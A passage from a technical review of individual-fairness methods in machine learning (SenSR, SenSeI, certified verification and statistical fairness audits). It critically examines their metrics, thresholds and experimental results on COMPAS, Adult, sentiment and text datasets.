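Duality offers a way out. If $\gamma$ is the drift budget and $R_i(w)$ is the width of the output range after widening person $i$'s box by $w$, then for any λ the quantity

$$\lambda\gamma + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{w \ge 0}\big\{R_i(w) - \lambda w\big\}$$

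is at least as large as the best division could achieve. Each maximum involves a single number, and because $R_i$ never falls as $w$ grows, a grid can bound it safely. A similar calculation, with an upper bound on each person's penalised loss, would certify SenSR's own measure. All three verification papers certify changes in output instead.

The description of the metric also needs correcting before anybody relies on it. Wicker and colleagues write the squared distance with the inverse of a matrix $S$, so movement in a direction with a large entry in $S$ adds little distance, and they make the box wide in that direction. They then set $S$ equal to SenSR's projector, which has no inverse and has zeros in the directions where movement should add no distance. Taken literally, with a metric that ignores only the gender column, this gives the box no width along gender, so the certificate would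 cover small changes in every feature except the one that matters. The experiments may have handled this differently.

### Fairness by construction

Verification often ends without an answer. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Biswas and Rajan examined 25 classifiers for three tasks. The verifier proved 19 unfair and none fair, and reached no conclusion on the other six. Its test was strict, since a classifier fails if the predicted class of even one possible person changes with the sensitive attribute.

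Zhang and Sun therefore try to make verification after training unnecessary. They start with a network that is fair but useless, such as one with small random weights that a verifier has checked. They then train it with updates designed to preserve fairness. These updates use randomised response, a survey technique that randomly alters sensitive answers to protect respondents. By induction, the final network is fair for every possible input. They report good accuracy and much shorter training times than methods that verify the network at every step.

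However, they guarantee only that two people who differ solely in the sensitive columns get the same predicted class. A model that never receives those columns satisfies this automatically, and Benussi and colleagues' results show how little withholding them can achieve when other features reveal the same information. For Adult, such a guarantee would allow different predictions for a husband and a wife with otherwise identical records, because marital role is a separate column. SenSR's metric includes some of these indirect signals, which makes the proof harder.

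Another option is to correct a network after training and prove that the correction works. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this, building on the same verification research.

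## Testing a finished model for unfair treatment

Many models are too large to verify formally, and many owners will not share the network. An auditor can still draw a sample of people and test whether it gives strong evidence that the model is unfair. Two such tests, developed by the SenSR researchers, run the worst-case search from training on a finished model and compare the result with a threshold the auditor chose in advance.

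### The robustness gap as a test statistic

Xue and colleagues' measure, the Fair Transport Hypothesis (FaiTH) statistic, is the robustness gap on the audit sample, with squared fair distance as the transport cost. They assume that people's features can take only finitely many combinations, so the auditor can run the model on each one and find the exact worst case by linear programming, without access to the model's weights or gradients.

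The auditor tests the hypothesis that the gap in the whole population is at most δ. They calculate a lower confidence limit for the gap and reject the hypothesis if the limit is above δ. With a 95% limit and a large sample, a model whose population gap is at most δ fails the test at most about 5% of the time.

Estimates of an ordinary average vary around the true value in a bell curve, which makes confidence limits easy to calculate. Estimates of the gap can behave differently because the budget caps them. Suppose that reversing a decision requires a squared distance of 0.1 and the budget is 0.01, enough to reverse decisions for 10% of people, and that the adversary can reverse decisions for exactly 10% of the population. A sample where that share is 9% gives a gap of 0.09, but a sample where it is 11% gives only 0.10, because the budget covers only 10%. The estimate can therefore fall below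 the true value but never exceed it, so its distribution is the lower half of a bell curve with a spike at the true value.

In this example, every λ between 0 and 10 solves the dual. Xue and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches a bell curve whenever the dual has a single solution, which they call the generic case, but may not when it has several.

The bootstrap, the usual way to estimate an unknown distribution, repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the data. It fails at such a kink. With 1,000 people, about 84% of the new samples hit the cap when the original sample's share is 11%, and about 14% do when it is 9%, but the correct figure is 50% in both cases. More data does not help, because the original sample's error shrinks at the same rate as the spread of the new samples.

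Xue and colleagues instead draw smaller samples of about $2\sqrt n$ people, or 63 out of 1,000, and rescale the results. The share varies about four times as much between these samples as between full-size ones, so the original share's error of a percentage point matters less.

### The COMPAS audit

In their audit of models that predict reoffending, Xue and colleagues set the distance between two defendants to zero if they differ only in race or gender, and to infinity otherwise. They count each wrong prediction as a loss of 1. The FaiTH statistic is then the share of defendants whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or gender were different. The budget has no effect, since every permitted change has distance zero. The statistic is a plain average over people, so the ordinary bootstrap would have worked here.

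Each of the 50 runs used 70% of the data for training and the rest for the audit. The last column of the table gives the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions.

| Model | FaiTH | 95% interval | Accuracy | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 67% | 0.26 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 65% | 0.08 |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 66% | 0.06 |
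| Fair representations | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 66% | 0.13 |
| Penalised regression, chosen with the test | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 66% | 0.22 |

The threshold was 0.0365, and only the last model passed on average. Xue and colleagues took this number from estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent, reasoning that a prediction tool should add no more error than the justice system already has. The comparison is strained because wrongful convictions have many causes, whereas every error counted here comes from changing a defendant's race or gender. It is hard to see why an auditor should tolerate a 3.65% rate of such errors.

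The unfair map gives more information than the pass-or-fail result. Among defendants over 45 whom logistic regression correctly predicted to reoffend, the map moved 31 black men and 19 white men into other demographic groups. The model would have predicted almost all of them not to reoffend if they had been white women, and four of them if they had been black women. Among defendants correctly predicted not to reoffend, the map changed young white men and women, and black women, to black men, whom the model would have predicted to reoffend. The map showed no such differences for defendants aged 25 to 45 or with one to three earlier crimes. An auditor could share this pattern with the developer without revealing anybody's data.

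Like the robustness gap in general, the map leaves out people the model already misclassifies. A black man whom the model wrongly flags doesn't appear in it, even if the model would clear a white woman with the same record.

Xue and colleagues chose the last model in the table by fitting logistic regressions with different penalties on coefficient size. They kept the models whose lower confidence limit was below the threshold and chose the most accurate of these. In the example they describe in detail, the chosen model dropped gender but kept race, which was the third variable to enter as they relaxed the penalty. A small coefficient for race seldom reverses a decision, so it barely affects the statistic. Filtering by the lower limit also lets more models pass when the sample is small, because the limit falls as the number of people does. A developer who wants evidence of fairness should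 require the upper limit to be below the threshold.

### Following the gradient for a fixed time

Continuous features such as age or income rule out a finite list. Maity and colleagues replace the exact search with a path that starts at a person's real features $x_0$ and climbs the penalised loss:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \nabla_x \big\{ \ell(\theta; X, y) - \lambda\, d_x(X, x_0)^2 \big\}, \qquad X(0) = x_0.$$

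The path stops at a fixed time $T$, whether or not it has reached a peak. A program follows it in short steps, much as SenSR does, and records each person's loss at the end divided by the loss at the start. If $S$ is the average of these ratios over $n$ people and $V$ their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$T_n = S - 1.645\,\frac{V}{\sqrt n}.$$

The model fails the test if the lower confidence limit for the average ratio exceeds 1.25. Because the stopping time is part of the ratio's definition, two auditors with the same settings get the same ratios, and standard theory about averages applies. The test requires access to the model's gradients, so Maity and colleagues consider it most suitable for internal investigators.

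The choice of the fixed time $T$ also changes what counts as fair. Suppose a logistic model gives somebody an 88% chance of the correct label, and moving along a sensitive direction incurs no penalty. Let $w$ be the model's weight on that direction and $m$ the score in favour of the correct label. Over a search of time $T$, $m + e^m$ falls by exactly $w^2 T$. The person's loss has risen by 25%, a ratio of 1.25, once $w^2 T$ reaches 1.81. At $T = 5$, the time used in the Adult audit below, the weight can be as large as 0.60 before the ratio exceeds 1.25. At $T = 50$ the limit is 0.19. Maity and colleagues prove that the test controls false alarms at every $T$, but a longer search applies a stricter definition of fairness, so a threshold of 1.25 can be interpreted only if the auditor also reports $T$.

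### From four-fifths to 1.25

The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines. Under this rule, an employer's selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert the fraction and allow a person's loss to rise to at most five-fourths of its original value.

The numbers match but the quantities differ. For the logarithmic loss, multiplying the loss by 1.25 raises the probability of the correct label to the power 1.25:

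| Chance of the correct label before | Chance after | Ratio of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.997 |
| 50% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.56 |

The two limits coincide only when the model initially gives a person's correct label a probability of 41%. The limit on the loss ratio is far stricter for people whose label the model predicts confidently, since a fall from 99.9% to 99% multiplies the loss by about ten. The test also averages the ratios, so if 99 out of 100 people have a ratio of 1, the remaining person can have a ratio as high as 26 without the average exceeding 1.25.

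Maity and colleagues offer a second version that divides the error rate after the search by the error rate before it. This ratio is easier to interpret, but it allows inaccurate models a larger increase in errors. With a limit of 1.25, a model's error rate may rise by 1.25 percentage points if it starts at 5%, but by 10 points if it starts at 40%. The logistic regression in the COMPAS audit failed with a gap of 0.06, but its error rate would rise only from 33% to 39%, a ratio of 1.18.

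The four-fifths rule is also a poor legal match for the gradient-flow test. The rule compares results between groups, whereas the test checks for different treatment of the same person, for which a 25% allowance is harder to defend. The rule's status is now uncertain too. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the Commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, although no final rule had appeared when the article was published. The statistics work with any threshold, but an auditor who uses 1.25 will need to justify it on stronger grounds than precedent.

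### The Adult audit

Maity and colleagues tested four ways of predicting income on ten random splits of the Adult data. None of the models received race or gender as a feature. The reductions method trains a classifier under a group fairness constraint, which here requires similar error rates across groups. The gender difference averages the differences between men and women in the rates of correct and false high-income predictions.

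| Model | Loss-ratio statistic | Runs rejected | Error-ratio statistic | Runs rejected | Gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 2.26 | 10 of 10 | 0.151 |
| Projection | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 1.80 | 8 of 10 | 0.147 |
| Reductions | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 3.28 | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |
| SenSR | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 1.08 | 0 of 10 | 0.074 |

SenSR passed at every stopping time the researchers tried, but it was the least accurate method. All the other models failed, though only after a long enough search.

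The projection model failed the audit nine times, even though it removes the sensitive subspace from its inputs before training. For projection and SenSR, Maity and colleagues estimated this subspace from the training data. For the audit, they estimated it again from the test data by fitting regressions that predict gender and race. If the two estimates had been identical, movement along the free directions could not have changed the projection model's output, and the model would probably have passed. Its failures suggest that small differences between two estimates of the same subspace can determine whether a model passes.

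SenSR passed the audit despite the same mismatch. But both estimates of the metric came from applying the same method to the same dataset, so the audit relied on the kind of metric SenSR had used in training. Passing is weak evidence that SenSR would pass an audit using a metric from another source, such as a causal model or human judgements.

### A metric that is off by a few degrees

Maity and colleagues studied such errors in a simulation with two features, where only differences in the second should matter. They tested logistic models with weights $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ on a grid from −4 to 4. With the correct metric, the result depended only on $\theta_1$, and the test accepted models with $\theta_1$ up to about 1.5. They then rotated the direction in which the metric ignores differences by 5 and 10 degrees. The test began to reject models with large values of $\theta_2$, but still accepted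 those with $\theta_1 = 0$ as fair.

A short calculation explains both findings. After a rotation by an angle β, the model's weight along the free direction is

$$\theta_1 \cos\beta + \theta_2 \sin\beta.$$

At 10 degrees, a model with weights (0, 4) has a weight of 0.69 in that direction, well below 1.5, so it passes. A model with weights (1.2, 4) now has 1.88 and fails, although it would pass under the correct metric. Conversely, a model with weights (−2, 4) has only −1.28 and passes, although it would fail under the correct metric. If the grid had gone further, even a perfectly fair model would have failed once $\theta_2$ exceeded about 8.6. The harm from a wrong angle therefore grows with the weight the model gives to legitimate features.

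(The paper's printed formula for the rotated metric lacks the term that multiplies the two differences together, so it describes a metric with a small charge on the first feature instead of a rotation. The reported results fit a real rotation better.)

Maity and colleagues also prove that the test tolerates small errors in the metric, but their bound contains the factor $e^{LT}$, where $L$ is an upper limit on how quickly the search direction can change. With the Adult settings (λ = 50 and $T = 5$), $L$ is about 100, so the factor is about $e^{500}$, and the simulation is much better evidence that the test tolerates such errors.

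### What a pass means

Both tests presume that the model is fair and require the auditor to show otherwise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to a legal presumption, and compares the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof. A regulator could reverse the presumption and require the developer to show that an upper confidence limit is below the threshold. FaiTH can support such a claim because its search is exact. The gradient-flow test can show only that one particular search found little unfairness.

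That search can miss a lot of unfair treatment. A decision tree has no slope for the search to follow, so every ratio is 1 and the tree passes however it treats people. The theory excludes trees by assuming a smooth gradient, but a network with flat regions can cause the same problem less visibly. Noise also hides unfairness. When the original loss is tiny, the ratio can be very large, which inflates the standard deviation. With 9,000 people, an average ratio of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 10, the statistic is 1.23 and the model passes.

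Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it, because the test controls the rate of false alarms and produces specific altered profiles that anyone can inspect. The result still depends on the metric, and the false-alarm guarantee does not cover a badly chosen one.

### When group fairness makes individual fairness worse

Reweighting and adversarial debiasing nearly removed the group differences on COMPAS, but more than doubled the FaiTH statistic. Xue and colleagues found a large coefficient on race in the reweighted model, which had equalised the groups by treating defendants with the same record differently. On Adult, the reductions method cut the gender difference from 0.151 to 0.001 but raised the test statistic from 3.68 to 5.71. Maity and colleagues suspect that this method also balances outcomes by treating similar people in different groups differently. The model never received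 gender as an input, so it would have had to do this through features correlated with gender.

The pattern has exceptions. In Maity and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, the reductions method lowered the statistic from 2.39 to 1.76, though it still failed the test in all ten runs. Training for individual fairness also need not harm groups, since SenSR halved the gender difference on the Adult dataset.

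Binns argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, and that the apparent conflict comes from unstated assumptions about why the groups differ. Suppose a college concludes that hardship costs applicants from one group an average of 100 points on an admissions test. It can set the metric so that an applicant from that group with 1,500 points is comparable to one from the other group with 1,600. Admitting both is then individually fair, and it also brings the groups' admission rates closer together. If the college instead believes that the difference reflects free choices, it has less reason to want equal admission rates.

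A FaiTH audit that puts applicants with equal test scores at distance zero would flag the first college's policy as unfair. The COMPAS results therefore show a conflict between group parity and one metric, and Binns is right that a different view of the injustice could justify a different metric. For example, if heavy policing inflates black defendants' arrest records, equal records may not mean equal conduct. The audit is still useful because it reveals that reweighting achieved parity through a large race coefficient. Whoever deploys the model should be prepared to defend that coefficient.

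### Audits without a fair metric

Later methods try to avoid specifying a metric. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, train an auxiliary model $a(x)$ to predict the protected attribute from the other features, then compare its gradient with that of the model under test, $f(x)$. For a single attribute, their basic measure is

$$\frac{\left|\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla a(x)\right|}{\|\nabla a(x)\|^2}.$$

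To a first approximation, this is how much the output changes when the features change by the smallest amount that raises the predicted attribute by one unit. The change in output is large when the model relies on the same features that reveal the attribute. If the auxiliary model is a logistic regression, the features change in the direction that SenSR's regression would find. If it is a neural network, the direction can vary from person to person.

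To test the method, Castiglione and colleagues merged pairs of real datasets so that they could control the bias and know which individuals the model treated unfairly. They scored each audit by average precision, which is 1 if the audit ranks every unfairly treated person above everybody else. Across eight datasets, a version of fAux that rescales the gradients to equal length scored between 0.82 and 1.00, while Maity and colleagues' unfair map scored between 0.40 and 0.82. The basic version did much worse when the two datasets' features were blended, scoring as low as 0.31. All versions performed poorly when the bias was weak or the auxiliary model was inaccurate, and at the lowest bias levels the method was sometimes no better than guessing.

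The comparison concerns how individuals are ranked, and it does not give fAux a controlled false-alarm rate. fAux also relies on predicting an attribute, which is different from tracing the attribute's effects. So in the earlier causal example, it would find no unfairness in the score "education plus income", although that score changes by 4 when gender flips.

Other auditors compare each person with their nearest neighbours. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Binita Maity, 2026) shows that the result of such an audit can change even when the model does not. If noise moves each person by at most $r$, the distance between any two people changes by at most $2r$. The neighbours are then certain to stay the same only if the nearest outsider is more than $4r$ further away than the furthest neighbour. In Maity's experiments, audits on COMPAS were less stable than audits on Adult or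 bank marketing data. She counts FaiTH among the neighbour-based audits, but it has no fixed number of neighbours, and the transport cost determines who moves where.

Two recent proposals examine single decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralises the features that stand in for a protected attribute and measures whether a hiring system's decision changes. It needs only query access, with no metric or causal model, but someone must still choose the stand-in features, a judgement much like choosing a sensitive subspace. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) uses background knowledge to translate the reasons for a decision into their equivalents for another group. It counts the decision as fair if at least one translated reason leads to the same result. Like Binns's adjusted test scores,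 this allows different raw features to count as equal merit, and the paper concludes that bias may sometimes be necessary for fairness.

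## What training achieved in experiments

Most experiments on SenSR and SenSeI come from the two papers that introduced them. Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on predicting the sentiment of words and on predicting incomes in the Adult dataset. Yurochkin and Sun then compared SenSeI with SenSR on abusive comments, short biographies and Adult. Nearly all the models were neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 2,000 units, and the results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data.

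### The sentiment of names

The sentiment task uses a list of positive words, such as "smart", and negative words, such as "anxiety". A network with 1,000 hidden units learns to classify the words from their embeddings and gets 95% of unseen words right. The training list contains no names, but the network would process many if a company used it to summarise reviews or news articles. A name has no sentiment, so every name should get the same score. Yurochkin and colleagues checked this with 94 first names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 of African Americans. Of the same 94 names, 48 are female and 46 are male.

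The sentiment score is the network's raw score for "positive" minus its raw score for "negative", which is the logarithm of the odds of a positive label. The race gap is the average sentiment score for white names minus the average for African-American names, and the gender gap compares female and male names in the same way. The cuisine gap, a check on something other than names, is the difference in sentiment score between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food.

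| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Embeddings corrected for gender bias | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Robust training with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projection | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, metric from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, metric from the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

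A race gap of 7.01 means that the odds of a positive label were about 1,100 times higher for a name at the white average than for one at the African-American average. With SenSR and the baby-name metric, the odds were 1.35 times higher, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Robust training with ordinary distance (the method of Sinha and colleagues) nearly halved the race gap without a fair metric and did better than projection on gender and cuisine. Some of SenSR's improvement may therefore come from robustness in general.

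A weakness of gaps in raw scores is that a model can reduce them by making all its scores less extreme. Dividing every score of the ordinary network by 23 would leave its decisions and its 95% accuracy unchanged but reduce the three gaps to about 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18, almost the same as SenSR's. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, demonstrated the effect on COMPAS. Pulling every predicted probability towards 50%, until differences were a tenth of their original size, cut the rate of measured fairness violations from 22% to zero without changing any decisions. The probabilities became nearly worthless, with a logarithmic loss of 0.681, compared with 0.693 for giving everybody 50%.

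SenSR probably did not shrink its scores this drastically, since its training loss penalises low-confidence predictions. The version with the 94 test names was certainly more selective, because it divided the race gap by 64 and the cuisine gap by less than four. The baby-name version reduced the three gaps by more similar factors of 23, 29 and 18, so the gaps alone can't show how much of the improvement is specific to names. It would help to know how widely that version's scores for ordinary positive and negative words were spread.

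### Overfitting to the metric

The last two rows of the table differ only in how Yurochkin and colleagues built the metric. The first metric ignores every direction in the span of the 94 test names, which stand in for an expert's list. The second ignores the 50 main directions in which the New York baby names differ. The first metric gave a smaller race gap, 0.11 instead of 0.30, but a cuisine gap almost five times as large.

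A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and misses the pattern behind them. The network overfitted on fairness because it learned to treat those 94 names alike, but not to ignore the wider associations with ethnicity and nationality that also separate "Italian" from "Mexican". The main directions in a large and varied list of names probably capture more of these associations. The number of directions does not explain the difference, since the 94 names can span up to 94 directions and the baby-name metric ignores only 50.

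Testing a model on the names that defined its metric is like testing it on its training data. The race gap of 0.30 is better evidence than the gap of 0.11, because 62 of the 94 test names were missing from the baby-name list. The cuisine test is informative but limited, because it uses only one pair of sentences. Yurochkin and colleagues call for datasets and procedures for checking whether fairness generalises. A developer could start by leaving some names, and some related words that are not names, out of the metric and using them for testing.

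### Income on Adult

A quarter of the people in the Adult dataset earn at least 50,000 dollars, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for low earners, which gives that model 50%.

Two further measures test how the model treats individuals. For spouse consistency, the researchers make two copies of each test person, one recorded as a husband and the other as a wife, and count how often both get the same prediction. For gender and race consistency, they make four copies, one for each combination of two genders and two racial categories, and count how often all four predictions agree. The group gaps in the table compare how often the model is right about men and women, or about white and non-white people, within the same income class. The table gives the larger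 of the two classes' gaps.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.216 | 0.105 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.192 | 0.086 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.110 | 0.078 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 0.053 | 0.064 |

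With ordinary training, about 15% of people would get a different prediction if listed as a wife rather than a husband. SenSR reduced this to 6.6% and SenSeI to 5.5%, but they lowered balanced accuracy by 4.0 and 6.1 points respectively. Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, halved the gender gap, but switching between husband and wife changed the prediction for more people than under ordinary training. CoCL, an earlier group-fairness method, did even worse on Adult. It lost about as much accuracy as SenSR and left a gender gap of 0.201.

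The table does not show that SenSeI is better than SenSR. SenSeI's lead on spouse consistency is 1.1 points, which is less than the standard error of SenSR's figure alone (1.2). SenSeI was less accurate and scored lower on gender and race consistency, so its clearest advantage is the smaller gender gap. Yurochkin and Sun also copied the other rows from the SenSR paper rather than retraining those models, and they trained SenSeI for 200,000 updates, compared with 12,000 for SenSR.

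The race gaps are imprecise because each test set has only about 190 non-white high earners. Non-white people make up 14% of the dataset, and 15% of them are high earners. If a model classifies 80% of those 190 people correctly, that share would vary by about three percentage points between test sets by chance alone. The difference between race gaps of 0.067 and 0.064 could therefore easily be due to chance.

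### What projection leaves behind

On Adult, projection scores 100% on gender and race consistency, and would do so whatever the network learned. The sensitive subspace contains the gender and race columns, so removing it makes the four copies of a person identical.

Husband and wife have separate columns in the data, and neither column is in the subspace. Projection removes only the part of the difference between them that lies along the direction the regression uses to predict gender. Suppose this direction is a unit vector with 0.6 for "husband", −0.6 for "wife" and the rest spread over other features. Removing it takes away 72% of the squared difference between a husband and an otherwise identical wife, and leaves 28%. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the network from putting a large weight on what remains, so spouse consistency rose by only two points, to 86.8%.

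SenSR reached 93.4% with the same subspace, and Yurochkin and colleagues conclude that it does much more than ignore the sensitive directions. The numbers support this, but the reason is less clear. SenSR could also have learned the network that was trained after projection. The adversary can't raise that network's loss by changing inputs along the sensitive directions, and its budget for all other changes on Adult was tiny. If SenSR had solved its training problem exactly, it should therefore have been about as accurate as projection. Instead, it was almost four points less accurate, but more consistent.

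Perhaps the small budget has a larger effect than its size suggests. Or an aggressive search for bad cases may lead the network to rely on fewer features, which would improve consistency but lower accuracy. For example, a network that ignored every feature would have perfect consistency and 50% balanced accuracy. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment on Adult didn't include that comparison.

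In audits by Maity and colleagues, SenSR passed every run, while projection failed nine of ten runs on Adult and two of ten on COMPAS. Vargo and colleagues, however, report that ordinary boosted trees reached 94.2% spouse consistency and 84.4% balanced accuracy without fairness training. SenSR improved the network it started from, but a developer could have done at least as well on this test by using boosted trees instead.

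### Comments and biographies

For the two text experiments, Yurochkin and Sun first adapted the language model BERT to the task, then froze it and applied the fair training only to a network with 2,000 hidden units that took BERT's output as input.

In the experiments on detecting abusive comments, prediction consistency is the share of comments for which the model gives all 50 versions the same classification. The versions differ only in one identity word, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Each training run used a random 25 of the 50 words, so half of the words were new to the model at test time.

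The biographies task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short text about them, using a dataset of 400,000 texts. Each text has only two versions, the original and one with the gender reversed. Yurochkin and Sun learned the metric by swapping pronouns. The test also swapped names and titles such as "Mr", so it went slightly beyond the changes used to learn the metric.

| Training | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
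|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| Logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

All three methods clearly beat ordinary training on consistency. Shrinking the scores can't explain this, because consistency depends only on decisions, which don't change when every score moves proportionally towards the threshold. But with SenSeI, nearly a quarter of the comments still got a different verdict for at least one identity word. Yurochkin and Sun did not report separate results for the 25 familiar words and the 25 new ones. That breakdown would have been useful because Garg and colleagues had found that logit pairing hardly helped with words outside its list.

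The ranking among the three methods is less certain. The consistency figures for comments have margins of about 4.5 points, and the paper doesn't state whether these are standard deviations or standard errors. In either case, SenSeI's one-point lead over logit pairing is too small to show a real difference. Its 4.4-point lead over SenSR is about 2.3 standard errors if the margins are standard deviations, but 0.7 if they are standard errors.

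On biographies the methods are practically tied, which makes sense. With only one possible swap per biography, logit pairing's random choice can't miss the worst one, so SenSeI's search has nothing to add. (The baseline also used a learning rate ten times lower than the other methods, chosen by a grid search, so the comparison with ordinary training is not perfectly clean.)

Neither text experiment includes projection, which is a serious omission for the comments. In that experiment, Yurochkin and Sun set the budget to zero, so the adversary could move only within the 25 sensitive directions. A network trained after deleting those directions would satisfy SenSeI's fairness condition exactly, without any search. It might have been less accurate or less consistent on real word swaps, but the published results don't show whether it would.

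### When fairness cost accuracy

Training did not reduce accuracy on biographies, but reduced it by about one point on sentiment, one to two on abusive comments, and four to six on Adult. The size of the drop probably depends on how much the sensitive directions reveal about the recorded label. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, and the sensitive subspace includes a combination of features that predicts gender. A model that stops using this information makes more mistakes about who is a high earner. Many abusive comments in the training data mention identity groups, so identity words also help to predict the label there. Biographies usually describe a person's work in some detail, so the pronouns add little to the prediction.

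Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can improve accuracy on biographies by removing misleading correlations. The gain in their experiment was 0.1 points with a margin of 0.3, so the evidence shows only that there was no measurable loss. They also varied SenSeI's fairness weight ρ. On biographies, consistency rose with ρ without reducing accuracy, while on comments there was a trade-off between the two.

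The experiments measure these accuracy losses against recorded labels, which may be biased. Benussi and colleagues found that SenSR slightly raised balanced accuracy on Adult and three other datasets, and they mention biased labels as a possible reason. Their result on Adult conflicts with the four-point loss in the original experiment. The two groups trained different networks with different settings, so the change in accuracy on Adult apparently depends on more than the method itself.

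Group gaps narrowed in every experiment, although neither method trains for group fairness. On Adult, the gender gap fell by 60% with SenSR and by 75% with SenSeI. For biographies, a typical gap between men and women in how often the model correctly predicted their occupation fell from 0.120 to 0.086 with SenSeI. For comments, the standard deviation of accuracy across nine identity groups fell from 0.081 to 0.052. One would expect this if the model had been treating the groups differently mainly because of the sensitive directions. Differences that come from other features remain, and none of the gaps on these three tasks disappeared.

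### Tests by other researchers

Two groups without ties to the SenSR researchers have trained SenSR models to compare with their own competing methods. The groups share one author, Matthew Wicker. Benussi and colleagues trained networks on Adult, German credit, credit default and crime data. On networks with more than one hidden layer, their solver-based training gave certified bounds that were better than SenSR's by an average factor of 27,739. That average is hard to interpret, because the ratio becomes enormous when the better method's bound is close to zero. For the single-layer network used in the original Adult experiment, the factor was about 60.

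Instead of Adult, Wicker and colleagues used three larger datasets built from US census data for 2015 to 2021. Ding, Hardt and colleagues had released these in 2021 in *Retiring Adult*. Adult is a limited test of fairness because it contains few high earners from minorities, as the race gaps showed, and because its task is to guess an income that has already been recorded, which is not a decision any lender or employer makes. On the newer data, SenSR was less accurate than a network trained without the gender column, by 3.8 points on income, 6.6 on employment and 1.2 on health cover. The loss of accuracy therefore also appears outside the original experiments.

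The gain in consistency has had no such confirmation. Both groups measure individual fairness by certified upper bounds, which can be high because they are loose. For people within a fair distance of 0.05, Wicker and colleagues could guarantee only that a SenSR model's output changed by at most 0.895 on average for income and 0.247 for employment. Neither group repeated the husband-and-wife test or the word swaps. Vargo and colleagues include SenSR in their table for Adult, but their figures match the original ones to the last digit and are presumably copies. There appears to be no independent replication of SenSR's or SenSeI's results on the original measures.

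A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), suggests that the metric may matter as much as the training algorithm. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues trained SenSR on Adult with a metric learned from pairs of comparable people instead of from a regression, and this version beat the original in almost every respect. Withholding gender from the classifier improved gender and race consistency, while including it gave better accuracy, better spouse consistency and smaller group gaps.

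### Current models

BERT is very small by 2026 standards, and there appears to be no published test of SenSR or SenSeI on a current large language model. The closest work is by Demir and colleagues, who used penalties on a model with four billion parameters, but without a fair metric or a transport budget. Their penalties did not lower the helpfulness score on prompts that mention no demographic group.

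Other recent work also alters sensitive details, but without changing the model's weights. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) changes the sensitive attributes in a prompt, compares Llama 3's predictions for the different versions, and corrects those that look unfair. This improved a measure of racial fairness by up to 27 percentage points on predictions of reoffending. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests a language model that grades call-centre staff, mainly by measuring how often a verdict flips when the names or role descriptions in a transcript change. This is roughly the reverse of prediction consistency.

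Researchers have also used SenSR's search to test models. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) studies organisations that hold different information about the same people and train a model together without pooling their data. The researchers attack the trained model by taking 20 gradient steps within a sensitive subspace, and count how often the attack succeeds.

Neither the SenSR paper nor the SenSeI paper describes real-world use. IBM's inFairness library makes both methods easy to try, but it is unclear whether any lender, employer or public agency has used them to train a working system.
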